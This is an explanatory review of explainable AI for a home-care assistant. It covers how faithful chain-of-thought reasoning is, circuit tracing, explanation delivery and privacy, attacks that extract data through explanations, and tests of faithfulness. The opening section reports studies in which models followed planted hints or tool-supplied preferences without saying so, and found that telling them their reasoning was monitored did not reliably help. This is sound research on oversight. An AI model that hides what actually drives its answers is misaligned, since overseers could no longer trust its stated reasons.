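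Chen, Benton and colleagues added six kinds of hint to exam questions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Models that reason in text may still be more faithful than models that don't. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that found them substantially more faithful, though that study tested only hints in which the user suggests an answer.

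The most relevant recent test for a home is by Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. An agent that runs a home gets most of its information from tools, for example when it queries a sensor or opens an email. Gema and colleagues gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. Some clues stated the preference directly, and others left the model to infer it from emails or browsing history. They measured three rates:

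- the cue-following rate (CFR), the share of answers that match the preference;
- the verbalized commitment rate (VCR), the share of those matching answers whose reasoning states a decision to follow the preference;
- the unverbalized adoption rate (UAR), the share of all answers that match the preference without stating such a decision.

The third follows from the other two:

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

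If 50 of 100 answers match the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 20 of those 50, then CFR is 0.5, VCR is 0.4 and UAR is 0.3.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from a message, even though the wording was identical. The gap in VCR ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap for only seven of them, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

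Some of the gap may be coincidence. Each question has two sides, so a model that ignored a tool's output could still match the preference by chance, and there would be no influence to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem, but don't eliminate it, by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the clue.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) is more encouraging. It tested eleven models with hints that they had to decode, for example by working out an arithmetic expression. If a model can't decode a hint without writing out the steps, its written reasoning has to show that it used the hint. The models also tended to write out the steps when they didn't need to. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the one about tools, because writing out how to decode a hint is different from stating a decision to follow someone's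 preference, and the caregiver's email would need no decoding.

It is also easier to show that an explanation leaves something out than to show that it is complete. If the agent's reasoning mentions the email, the agent passes the test for that email, but something else in its input may also have influenced it. The tester can only check for influences that somebody thought to plant.

### Tracing the computation inside the model

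Researchers can also look for reasons in a model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin on probes, which are small classifiers trained on that activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint, and they did so as well as a language model that read the full reasoning afterwards. But a probe doesn't show how the hint leads to the answer.

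Circuit tracing, a method from Anthropic, tries to show that. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a replacement for parts of the network that uses a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active at once. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". For one prompt, software then draws an attribution graph with the input words, the active features and the possible outputs as nodes. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the weight of the arrow from a feature s to a node t as

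A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is how active the feature is and w is its direct influence on t. A feature with an activity of 2 and an influence of 0.3 contributes 0.6. The software drops the weakest nodes and arrows, and researchers group related features and name the groups.

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". To check this, they replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". In another case, the model correctly added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation, describing the method taught in school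 of carrying the one.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph showed only part of what the model did. Naming and grouping the features by hand is also slow, and much of the work in 2026 has tried to speed this up. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features, and it recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. These questions resemble the Dallas one, so researchers knew in advance which step to look for. The 97% therefore doesn't mean that tracing now works on nearly every prompt. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the descriptions as well. They found groups of features behind a prompt's success in getting Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful advice, and could steer the model's behaviour by changing them.

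Other methods compare a model's internal activity with its stated reasoning. The paper on circuit-guided discrepancy builds graphs for selected words in a chain of thought and uses them to detect reasoning that doesn't match the internal activity. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the activity at each word into text and train a classifier to find where the stated reasoning diverges from it.

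### What happens to sensor data inside the model

One study, *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026), examined internal activity when a language model receives sensor data, although it didn't use attribution graphs. Four models received sensor data that always indicated the correct activity and a user's statement that claimed a different one. With raw numbers from motion sensors on the body, the models almost never chose the correct activity. With logs from home sensors, the three smaller models chose it in 8% to 10% of cases and the largest in 37.5%. All four are much smaller than the best current models, which may do better.

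In the flat, the resident might tell the assistant that she has taken her pills when the sensor log shows that the cabinet stayed shut. These results suggest that a small model would probably accept her account over the log. Sometimes that would be correct, for example if the sensor's battery were dead. The caregiver would still need to know that the assistant had disregarded the log, and its answer might not reveal this.

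To find out why the models ignored the sensors, Zhang and colleagues measured how each source changed the model's internal state just before it answered. Only part of such a change affects the choice between answers, and they calculated

context integration ratio = size of the part that affects the answers / size of the whole change

This ratio was between 0.03 and 0.08 for the body sensors, close to what a random change would give, and between 0.07 and 0.17 for the user's statement. The numbers from the sensors changed the model's state, but mostly in ways that did not affect the answer.

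They then pushed the state in the direction of the correct answer, which flipped 80.2% of the wrong answers, while random pushes of the same size flipped none of 802. But they calculated this direction from the difference between the two answers, so a push along it raises the correct answer's score almost by definition. A better test removed the part of the change that came from the user's statement. For one model and dataset, this flipped 30% of the wrong answers and random removals flipped none, so the statement caused at least some of the errors. Their proposed repair raised accuracy on the body-sensor data from almost zero to between 22% and 28%, but guessing among the four possible answers would give 25%.

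The models in this study only answered questions, and no one seems to have published a trace of a language model acting on devices in a home. One obstacle is the time tracing takes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a graph for one simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip. An agent that reads several sensors, opens an email and decides not to send an alert produces many steps of output, each of which might need its own graph. Tracing also requires access to the model's internals. A council that uses a commercial assistant doesn't have this access, so it would have to ask the company that runs the model to do the tracing.

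## When, to whom and on what device an explanation is given

After a program computes an explanation, a designer still has to decide when to deliver it, how much to include, who may see it and which device should present it. Suppose the system in the flat correctly traces its report of a missed dose to the cabinet sensor, which stopped sending data on Tuesday. If that explanation stays in a log on the vendor's server, or reaches the caregiver as the ninth item in a list while she is driving, she will probably still phone her mother about the pills.

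### What people ask for

In 2009 Lim and Dey studied which information people want from context-aware applications and when they want it. Systems of the time could mostly answer "what", "why", "why not" and what the inputs were, but people asked a wider range of questions. In *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (2011), they tested a prototype, Laksa, that let people ask almost anything. Laksa shows friends and colleagues whether someone is available, based on the person's location, movement, surrounding sound, phone ringer and calendar, and on who is asking. Twelve people acted out scenarios around a university campus, such as a phone ringing loudly in a library, and used the explanations to find out what had happened.

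Participants used explanations most when Laksa seemed to have made a mistake. When checking on a friend, most looked only at the friend's current readings unless something seemed wrong. Several complained that there were too many reasons, as many as nine for one status, and most paid attention to only one to three features of movement or sound. Some preferred the certainty score because it was a single number. One participant believed a friend was listening to music because the certainty score was 93%, and was confused to learn that the friend had been talking.

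Lim and Dey recommended showing much less at first and letting people ask for more. Their study is better evidence of which questions people choose than of how often they would ask unprompted, because an experimenter walked beside each participant and prompted them to investigate.

### On request, after a surprise or before an action

*V-SHiNE* (Sadeghi, Scholz and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated home in which researchers can compare ways of delivering explanations. The home can show an explanation automatically, show one on request or let the user ask follow-up questions in a chat. In one scenario, a user cannot turn off a heater. The first explanation is that the room is below 15°C. A follow-up question can reveal that a window is open and it is cold outside, which is more useful because the user can close the window.

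Automatic explanations work best when something visible has happened. Trapp and colleagues note that people can be surprised when an expected event doesn't happen, and then there may be no obvious moment to give an explanation. If the resident misses a dose and no alert goes out, the caregiver has to discover the problem herself before she can ask about it. Their participants also favoured plain reasons when time was short, so an alert could give the reason first and leave advice on preventing the next one for later.

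Explaining an action before it happens can prevent some surprises. *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026) describes a chat interface for creating reminders. The interface explains which cues from the home it would use, and the user can confirm, change or reject them. A caregiver setting up medicine alerts this way could learn that "missed" means no recorded dose between six and nine, and object that her mother often sleeps late. Discussing this during setup might prevent many false alerts.

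### SmartEx: a different answer for each person

Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues (2024), in *SmartEx*, tailor explanations of rule-based automation to the person asking. In their example, the television in an office kitchen keeps muting itself because Bob has written a rule that silences it during nearby meetings. The software produces an explanation in five steps:

1. Someone asks what happened by voice, by scanning a tag with a phone or through a dashboard.
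2. The software lists the rules that could have muted the television.
3. It searches the recent log for a rule whose conditions were met beforehand and whose other actions happened at the same time as the muting.
4. It chooses how much to reveal, based on what the person is doing, how often they have faced this situation in the past three months, their technical knowledge and their role.
5. A template turns the result into a sentence, which the system reads aloud and displays on a phone or in a browser.

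A full explanation gives the rule, its author and the events that triggered it. Shorter versions give only the events, only the rule, or only the fact that somebody's rule ran. For example, Bob already knows his own rule, so he learns only that a meeting is going on in room 1 and the television is playing. His colleague Alice gets the full explanation. Dana, a visitor, learns only that a rule Bob set up has just run.

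The search assumes that no rules duplicate or conflict with one another, which is often untrue in a real home. The fourth step also has a privacy flaw because it can ignore role. It starts with all four versions and removes unsuitable ones by applying the criteria in order, with role last, but skips any criterion that would remove every remaining version.

Someone who asks about the same situation a second time can't get the full explanation or the simplest one. A guest may receive only the simplest, so applying the role criterion to a guest's second request would leave no explanation to give, and the software ignores the criterion. Dana could therefore learn about the meeting in room 1 by asking twice. Applying the role criterion first, and never skipping it, would close this gap.

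Sadeghi and colleagues tested a prototype in their own laboratory and report one scenario, in which all three people ask for an explanation for the first time. This shows that the software can generate tailored explanations, but the researchers did not test whether people found them more useful than a single explanation for everyone.

### XAIR: when glasses should explain

Augmented reality glasses can show someone an explanation at any moment, so bad timing is a bigger problem than on a phone. *XAIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is a design framework for such explanations, based on earlier research, a survey of 506 people and three workshops with 12 experts. In the survey, 89.7% wanted explanations, but only 13.8% wanted them all the time, and 63.4% wanted them only when the situation called for them.

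The framework asks designers to consider five factors. In the table, the caregiver is wearing such glasses when a missed-dose alert arrives.

| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| User state | She is driving and has little attention to spare |
| Contextual information | The road is busy and the car is quiet |
| System goal | To help her deal with a possible error |
| User goal | To find out whether the alert is reliable |
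| User profile | She knows little about AI and has seen such alerts before |

Eight guidelines cover when, what and how to explain. An explanation should always be available, but the glasses should normally give it only on request. They should give it automatically only if the wearer has attention to spare and either is surprised, is unfamiliar with the output or is dealing with an uncertain model. The first explanation should be short and focus on "why", with details on request. It should use the same channel as the output unless that channel is busy, and text should come before graphics. Where possible, it should appear on the object it concerns, for example by circling the diseased spots on a plant's leaves.

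Under these guidelines, the caregiver who is driving should not get an automatic explanation, even if the alert surprises her. If she asks for one, it should be spoken. When the model's confidence is very low, Xu and colleagues think the system should prompt the user with a question before making a suggestion, which is similar to what Bellotti and Edwards advised in 2001.

Xu and colleagues draw the guideline's emphasis on "why" from their experts and earlier studies rather than from the survey. Only 31.6% of respondents considered "why" and "why not" explanations useful, compared with 41.5% for information about inputs and outputs and 37.1% for how the system works in general.

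Ten designers first tested the framework by planning explanations for two recipe suggestions before and after seeing it. Nine changed their designs and preferred the new ones. Twelve other people then tried two of the resulting designs on a HoloLens 2 headset. In one, the system was set up to mistake steak for salmon, and the explanation showed why the error had happened and how to correct it. These participants strongly preferred having explanations.

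But the alternative they saw had no explanations. A comparison with the designers' original ideas would have been a better test of the framework. The headset also did not detect the wearer's state or goals, so the experiment could not show whether glasses can identify a good moment to interrupt. The experts and designers all worked for a technology company, and the survey covered only recommendations, such as music and recipes, which have less serious consequences than a missed-dose alert.

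### Explaining one person's behaviour to another

In a shared home, explaining what a device did often reveals what one of the residents did. Suppose two people share a flat and one asks why the heating came on during the night. The answer is that someone came home at ten past two. She was in bed, so she knows who it was even if the answer leaves out the name. "A presence rule ran" reveals just as much if she knows what the rule does. In a home with two residents, giving no reason may be the only way to protect the other person's privacy.

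People who didn't install the devices have less control over how explanations are given. *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022) describes research in which occasional users depended on the main user's knowledge and settings, and access to devices followed existing power relations, such as those between parents and children. It also mentions a prototype by Zeng and Roesner that restricts access to devices by location or requires supervision. A similar restriction on explanations could let a visitor ask about the sensors in the room she is in without seeing last night's log.

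The visitor would still need a way to ask for an explanation. SmartEx's tags could help, since scanning one takes less effort than setting up an app, but she would have to notice the tag. Filtering explanations by who asks also requires the software to identify her as a guest, and visitors may object to being identified more than to the sensors.

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) proposes that a home AI should give each person whichever fact or step in its reasoning they are least likely to know or accept. This makes sense for a puzzled user, but it can undermine privacy, because a fact one resident doesn't know may be one that another wants to keep private. The paper also notes that some uses, such as medical and legal ones, need explanations that are complete or consistent between people. Similarly, council staff deciding whether someone can still live alone should not get an explanation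 that leaves out whatever the software expects them to know.

Giving a caregiver a more detailed explanation usually means more surveillance of the resident. "Medicine not taken" discloses one thing about her, while "She stayed in the bedroom until 9.40 and the cabinet stayed shut" also discloses when she got up. People readily infer more from such details than they are told. In the Laksa study, one participant saw that a friend's phone was lying flat and decided he was "probably sleeping or taking a nap or eating". A caregiver who guesses in this way may be misled, or may correctly infer something private about the resident.

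One compromise would be to report the condition of the equipment first, for example that the cabinet sensor has sent no data since Tuesday. The caregiver could then request a record of the resident's movements if she needed it, and the resident could see the request. This would explain a failure caused by a flat battery without revealing anything about the resident's morning. It would not help when the system failed to count a cabinet opening because it was too brief, since explaining that error means describing what the resident did.

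### What attackers can work out

Explanations can also reveal more information than intended. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists three kinds of attack that use explanations. Attackers may find out whether someone's data was used to train a model, reconstruct private information about an input, or copy the model.

The first attack works because models are often more confident about examples they were trained on. *DeepLeak* (2026) explains that when a model is confident, small changes to the input hardly affect its output, so the feature scores are low and vary little. An attacker who sees such scores can guess that the record was in the training data. If a vendor had trained its model only on the homes of people with dementia, a correct guess would reveal a diagnosis.

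Feature scores can also reveal the input. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's weight. Suppose a model of this kind adds 0.02 to a risk score for each night-time trip to the bathroom, and the average is two trips. A Shapley value of 0.08 then means four trips more than average, so anyone who knows the weight and the average can work out that the resident made six. Neural networks have no such simple formula, but *DeepLeak* describes attacks that reconstructed private inputs from Shapley values on leading commercial machine-learning services.

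Counterfactuals can reveal information about other people. X-CHAR takes its counterfactuals from the training recordings, so a user may see part of someone else's day. *SoK* (2026), a review of published attacks and defences, cites work on linking counterfactuals to real individuals. One common defence is differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of noise to limit how much anyone can learn about a single record. The noise can make an explanation less accurate, which is a serious problem if the caregiver needs to know which sensor failed.

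These attacks take some skill. In most homes, information is more likely to leak through an ordinary sentence sent to a relative who has permission to read it.

### What an explanation costs on a small device

Keeping sensor data at home avoids some of these risks, but a small device must then compute the explanations. Recent measurements are much better than the 695 seconds that SHAP took per activity on Das and colleagues' desktop computer, which made this seem impractical.

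In *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning*, Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda (2026) ran a neural network on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, in a South African cold room for apples. It predicted the next temperature about every five minutes and computed SHAP scores only when the prediction fell outside the safe range of −0.5°C to 1°C.

| Measurement | Result |
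|---|---|
| Time for the network to make a prediction | 228 ms |
| Extra time for SHAP | 195 ms |
| Average processor use without SHAP | 1.89% |
| Average processor use with SHAP | 2.42% |
| Energy for the whole system | about 0.2 kWh a day, or 0.7 Wh per prediction |

Taguta and colleagues did not measure the energy for SHAP separately, but the whole system drew about 8 watts on average. At that rate, running SHAP for 195 milliseconds would use roughly 0.0004 Wh, less than a thousandth of the energy per prediction. Nearly all the electricity went into keeping the equipment switched on. They used a gradient-based version of SHAP, so these times don't apply to versions that rerun the network thousands of times.

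Explaining only the alarms saves work, but it leaves missed alarms unexplained. The device could save its inputs so that someone can compute an explanation later, provided the device was working at the time. The cold-room system was down for 79 hours over 24 days because of problems such as flat batteries and power cuts, and it made no predictions while it was down.

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) examined models that detect attacks on networks of household and other connected devices. It looked for a way to explain fewer of the models' decisions while still explaining the attacks they missed. On test data with equal numbers of attacks and normal traffic, a selective policy explained about 90% of the missed attacks and reduced computing by 28% to 32%. When the policy explained 95% of them, the reduction was only 15% to 23%.

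The choice of model mattered far more. Explaining 5,000 cases took 701 seconds for a random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, although both combine many decision trees. But XGBoost's most important features changed more often when Tolay altered the inputs slightly.

Much less is known about microcontrollers, the tiny chips in many sensors and wearables. Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, note that methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM are difficult to run on these chips. They also found little research on the resources needed to produce explanations for users on them. They compared methods using estimated resource use and did not run them on a microcontroller.

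A sensor can instead send its data to a hub or a server. In 2011, Laksa split the work between a phone, which calculated summaries of sound and movement, and a server, which used them to infer the activity and produce the explanation. Summaries reveal less than a recording, but the server could still tell whether someone was talking.

Singh and Roy (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, tested factory, vehicle and healthcare tasks and reported that an explanation took 127 milliseconds on the device, 95 in the cloud and 68 on a nearby server. Their system averaged 42 milliseconds because it reused stored explanations for 72% of requests, where a similar input had received the same prediction. These figures deserve some caution because one of the paper's examples treats LIME as unusable with convolutional networks, although it works with any classifier.

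Reusing a stored explanation is also risky when someone asks because of a small difference. Two mornings in the flat may look almost identical and both lack a "take medicine" label, but on one the cabinet stayed shut and on the other it opened for twenty seconds. An explanation stored from the first morning would be wrong for the second. Reusing it would save less than a tenth of a second, which a caregiver reading her phone would not notice.

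## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

An explanation can reach the caregiver quickly, in plain words, and still be wrong about how the network produced its label. This is hard to check because nobody can look up the correct explanation of a neural network's output. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by changing the input, the network or the training data and checking whether the explanation is consistent with what happens. Kundu and colleagues note that researchers in activity recognition still commonly just look at explanations and judge whether they seem sensible.

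### Deleting the readings that rank highest

The most common test deletes readings in order of their scores. If an explanation is faithful, deleting the readings it ranks highest should lower the output quickly, and deleting those it ranks lowest should change little.

Suppose the network in the flat gives "take medicine" a probability of 0.90. An explanation ranks the cabinet first, followed by movement in the kitchen, the bedroom and the hall. A tester sets these readings to zero one after another and reruns the network each time.

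| Readings deleted | Probability, highest-ranked first | Probability, lowest-ranked first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The average difference is 0.53. Researchers call this the degradation score, and Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, write it as

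DS = (1/m) × Σᵢ (pᵢ, lowest-ranked first − pᵢ, highest-ranked first)

where m is the number of deletions and pᵢ is the probability after i of them. The score runs from −1 to 1, and random rankings average about zero. The tester needs both orders because some replacement values lower the output wherever they go.

Baer and colleagues tested five methods on four sets of recordings. Plain gradients often scored near zero or below, while integrated gradients and occlusion were among the best. Occlusion has an advantage because it scores readings in almost the same way as the test, by replacing them and recording the change in output.

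A low score doesn't always mean that the explanation is wrong. *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-based Health Monitoring* (2026) describes a seizure detector whose label changed in only 9.7% of cases when the top-ranked component was removed, and in 38.2% when the top six were removed. The paper interprets this as a sign that the detector relies on many components at once, which is plausible, but a poor ranking could produce the same numbers.

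### Inputs the network never saw

Deleting a reading means replacing it with another value, and the resulting input may be unlike anything in the training data. If the tester sets kitchen movement to zero but leaves the cabinet reading alone, the grid shows a cabinet opening in an empty kitchen. If the label's probability then falls, the tester can't tell from this test whether kitchen movement had supported the label or the network handles such an unusual grid badly.

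Setting readings to zero causes a different problem for "sleep". An empty grid already looks like a sleeping resident, so removing readings barely lowers the output, and even a perfect explanation would probably score close to zero. Citing a shut cabinet also can't raise an explanation's score, because that reading is already zero.

Baer and colleagues found this kind of unevenness in real recordings. A replacement value could work well for one label and barely affect another, and the replacements with the best average scores often had the largest gaps between labels. They suggest subtracting a penalty for the gap from the average. If a method scores 1 on one of two labels and 0 on the other, its average is 0.5 and its penalty is 0.5, so its adjusted score is zero.

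Altering body-tracking data can produce physically unrealistic inputs. *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP* (Saleh and Tabatabaei, 2026) explains a network that detects falls from the positions of 25 joints. Its method, which averages Shapley values over neighbouring video frames, scored 0.91 on a deletion test, compared with 0.89 for ordinary SHAP and 0.82 for Grad-CAM. But Saleh and Tabatabaei measured positions from the hip and replaced deleted values with zero, so deleting a knee moves it to the hip.

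Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024), in *From Movements to Metrics*, avoided impossible bodies by moving joints slightly instead of deleting them. They began with 2.5 cm, which is within the normal error of the camera. Their main measure was

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

where x′ is the recording after moving the k joints with the highest scores. A faithful explanation should have a higher PGI than random scores. For the activity "writing", which the network often got wrong, random scores did better than Grad-CAM and a close relative of it at every distance except 80 cm. The likely reason is that the network's output hardly changed whichever joints they moved. So realistic changes may be too small to test the explanation, while changes large enough to affect the output may be unrealistic.

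*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists other choices that matter, including how much the tester removes at a time, what replaces it, and whether the tester tracks the predicted label or the correct one. Deletion tests can also give high scores to nonsensical explanations. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), Poppi and colleagues built a deliberately wrong method for images, Fake-CAM, and it scored higher than leading methods on common measures.

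### Retraining without the deleted readings

One remedy is to retrain the network on data with the same readings missing, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. If accuracy still falls, the deleted readings contained information that the others did not. Hooker and colleagues tried this on images in 2019 and found that several methods performed about as well as random rankings.

*TimeSliver* (2026) adapts the test to time series by keeping only the top-ranked moments, setting the rest to zero in both the training and test data, and retraining. It averages the accuracy over four network designs, so the result depends less on any one design.

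However, retraining produces a different network. Suppose two kitchen sensors always agree, and the original network relied on only one of them. An explanation that ranks that sensor first is right, but when the sensor is removed, the retrained network can use the other one and be just as accurate. The test measures what information the data contain, which may differ from what the original network used.

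The pattern of gaps can also reveal the label. If the explanations for "cooking" always keep the early evening and those for "sleep" always keep the small hours, a retrained network could learn the label from which hours are left. A council that buys a finished system usually can't retrain it.

### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that leave the input unchanged. In the first, the tester replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputes the explanation after each layer. This removes what the network learned, so its explanations should change. In the second, the tester shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised them. If the new network's explanation is the same as the original's, the explanation can't depend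 on any real connection between the inputs and their labels.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Two popular methods for images, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed. Their maps barely changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained network.

After randomisation, the signs of the integrated gradients scores no longer matched the originals, but the map of scores still looked like the input. With a baseline of zero, a reading of zero always scores zero. So even if the network in the flat had random weights, its explanations would cite only sensors that had detected something. A caregiver could easily be convinced by an explanation that cites movement by the stove during dinner.

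*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result also depends on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. When an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object because there is little else to highlight.

Passing both tests is weak evidence that an explanation matches the model. A program that generated random scores on every run would also pass, because its explanations would always change.

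### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also build artificial data in which they know what distinguishes one label from another, much as they plant hints to test a language model's stated reasons. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 datasets, most with recordings of 50 features over 50 time steps. In a typical one, they raised the values inside a small block of features and times for one label and lowered them for the other. They trained networks to over 95% accuracy and checked whether the highest scores fell inside the block.

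The methods often found the right times but not the right features, because they gave nearly every feature at an important moment a high score. In the flat, such an explanation would correctly identify ten past eight but score the hall and the bedroom as highly as the medicine cabinet. For long short-term memory networks, the kind Das and colleagues used, deleting the top-ranked values lowered accuracy no more clearly than deleting values at random.

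Ismail and colleagues proposed a fix that first scores each moment, then scores features only within the moments that matter. On a measure where 1 means finding the whole block and nothing else, this raised the score for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. This is a real improvement, but the results are still far from reliable.

Their artificial data also revealed a problem with deletion tests. The methods whose top-ranked values caused the steepest fall in accuracy when deleted were usually among the worst at finding the block. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* compared the two kinds of test more closely in 2025, using eight artificial datasets with two labels each. In seven of them, explanations located the planted pattern better for the label with the larger or longer pattern, but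 deletion scores favoured the other label in six. For individual recordings, the correlation between the two tests ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

The deletion tests may still be right, because a network can recognise a long raised stretch from its edges alone. An explanation that marks only the edges would then be faithful, although it misses most of the pattern. Researchers know which pattern they planted, but not which part of it the network uses. Software such as *xaitimesynth* (2026) now makes these datasets easy to generate, but it doesn't solve this problem.

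### Results from 2026

In newer benchmarks, no method is clearly best. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compared methods on five networks that use hospital records. The scores below measure how far a network's output falls when the tester replaces the values a method ranks highest, so higher scores are better.

| Network | The paper's new method | Ismail and colleagues' repair | Integrated gradients |
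|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| Discrete, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.049 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.067 |

The 2020 repair scored slightly higher than integrated gradients on all five networks, though some gaps are about as large as the reported uncertainty. The new method was best on four networks and far behind on the fifth, so a method's good score on one network is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

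*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) tested explanations on recordings of human activity and epilepsy. Its classifier, like X-CHAR, makes decisions through a layer of concepts. TimeX and TimeX++, two recent methods that learn which parts of the input to mask, did no better than random rankings. Adding a post hoc explainer to a model that is interpretable by design may therefore make its explanations worse.

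### Small changes in the input

A stability test makes a change that shouldn't matter and measures how much the explanation changes. For example, moving a joint by less than the camera's error shouldn't shift the explanation from the right knee to the left elbow. Pellano and colleagues got more sensible results from this test than from PGI. The two real explanation methods were consistently more stable than random scores.

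Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, test four kinds of change: slight noise, duplicated features, small updates to the model and gradual drift in the data. Their index is

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is the average change in the explanation. If Δ is 0.25, the index is 0.8. They found widespread instability in gradient-based and Shapley-based methods on data that included brain waves, electricity demand and phone recordings of people walking, sitting and standing. For the council, model updates may be the most important of the four. If the vendor's monthly update leaves the alerts the same but changes the reasons, staff can't compare this month's explanations with last month's.

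A useless explanation can easily be stable. A program that gave "the cabinet" as the reason for every label would have an ERI of 1. The most stable measures in Sengupta and colleagues' tests included general statistics of how inputs and outputs vary together, which do not explain individual predictions.

### When methods disagree

If no test is conclusive, a developer might run several explanation methods and check whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results disagreed.

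Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' descriptions into six measures. Two of the simplest are

feature agreement = share of the top k features that both explanations include

rank agreement = share of the top k features that both explanations put in the same position

Suppose SHAP's top three sensors for a "take medicine" label are, in order, the cabinet, kitchen movement and the fridge, while LIME's are kitchen movement, the cabinet and the hall. Feature agreement is 2/3 because two of the three sensors appear in both lists, but rank agreement is zero because no sensor has the same position in both.

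They then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. The test most like the flat used a long short-term memory network that sorted news stories by topic. For the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features, so it could be a problem for a grid of 990 cells. LIME and SHAP disagreed much less when explaining images divided into large patches, where feature agreement was 0.95. Grouping the flat's readings by room and quarter of an hour might reduce disagreement in the same way.

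Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know. Without a clear basis for choosing, a vendor can also pick whichever explanation suits it.

Two methods can disagree without either making a mistake, as integrated gradients and Shapley values did over stove use and kitchen movement, and they can agree when both are wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that their explanations agree more. This spares developers from choosing between conflicting explanations, but agreement produced by training is poor evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model.

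### A limit on what feature scores can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that people cannot reliably answer some common questions from feature scores, however carefully the scores are computed. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

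The questions concern what happens near the current input. For instance, would the output rise if one feature rose slightly? Does the output respond to that feature at all? The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
- The model could be any of a rich set, including models that behave in a given way inside this range and follow almost any pattern of straight segments outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this.

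Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide between two possible behaviours. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No way of reading the scores can guarantee anything better.

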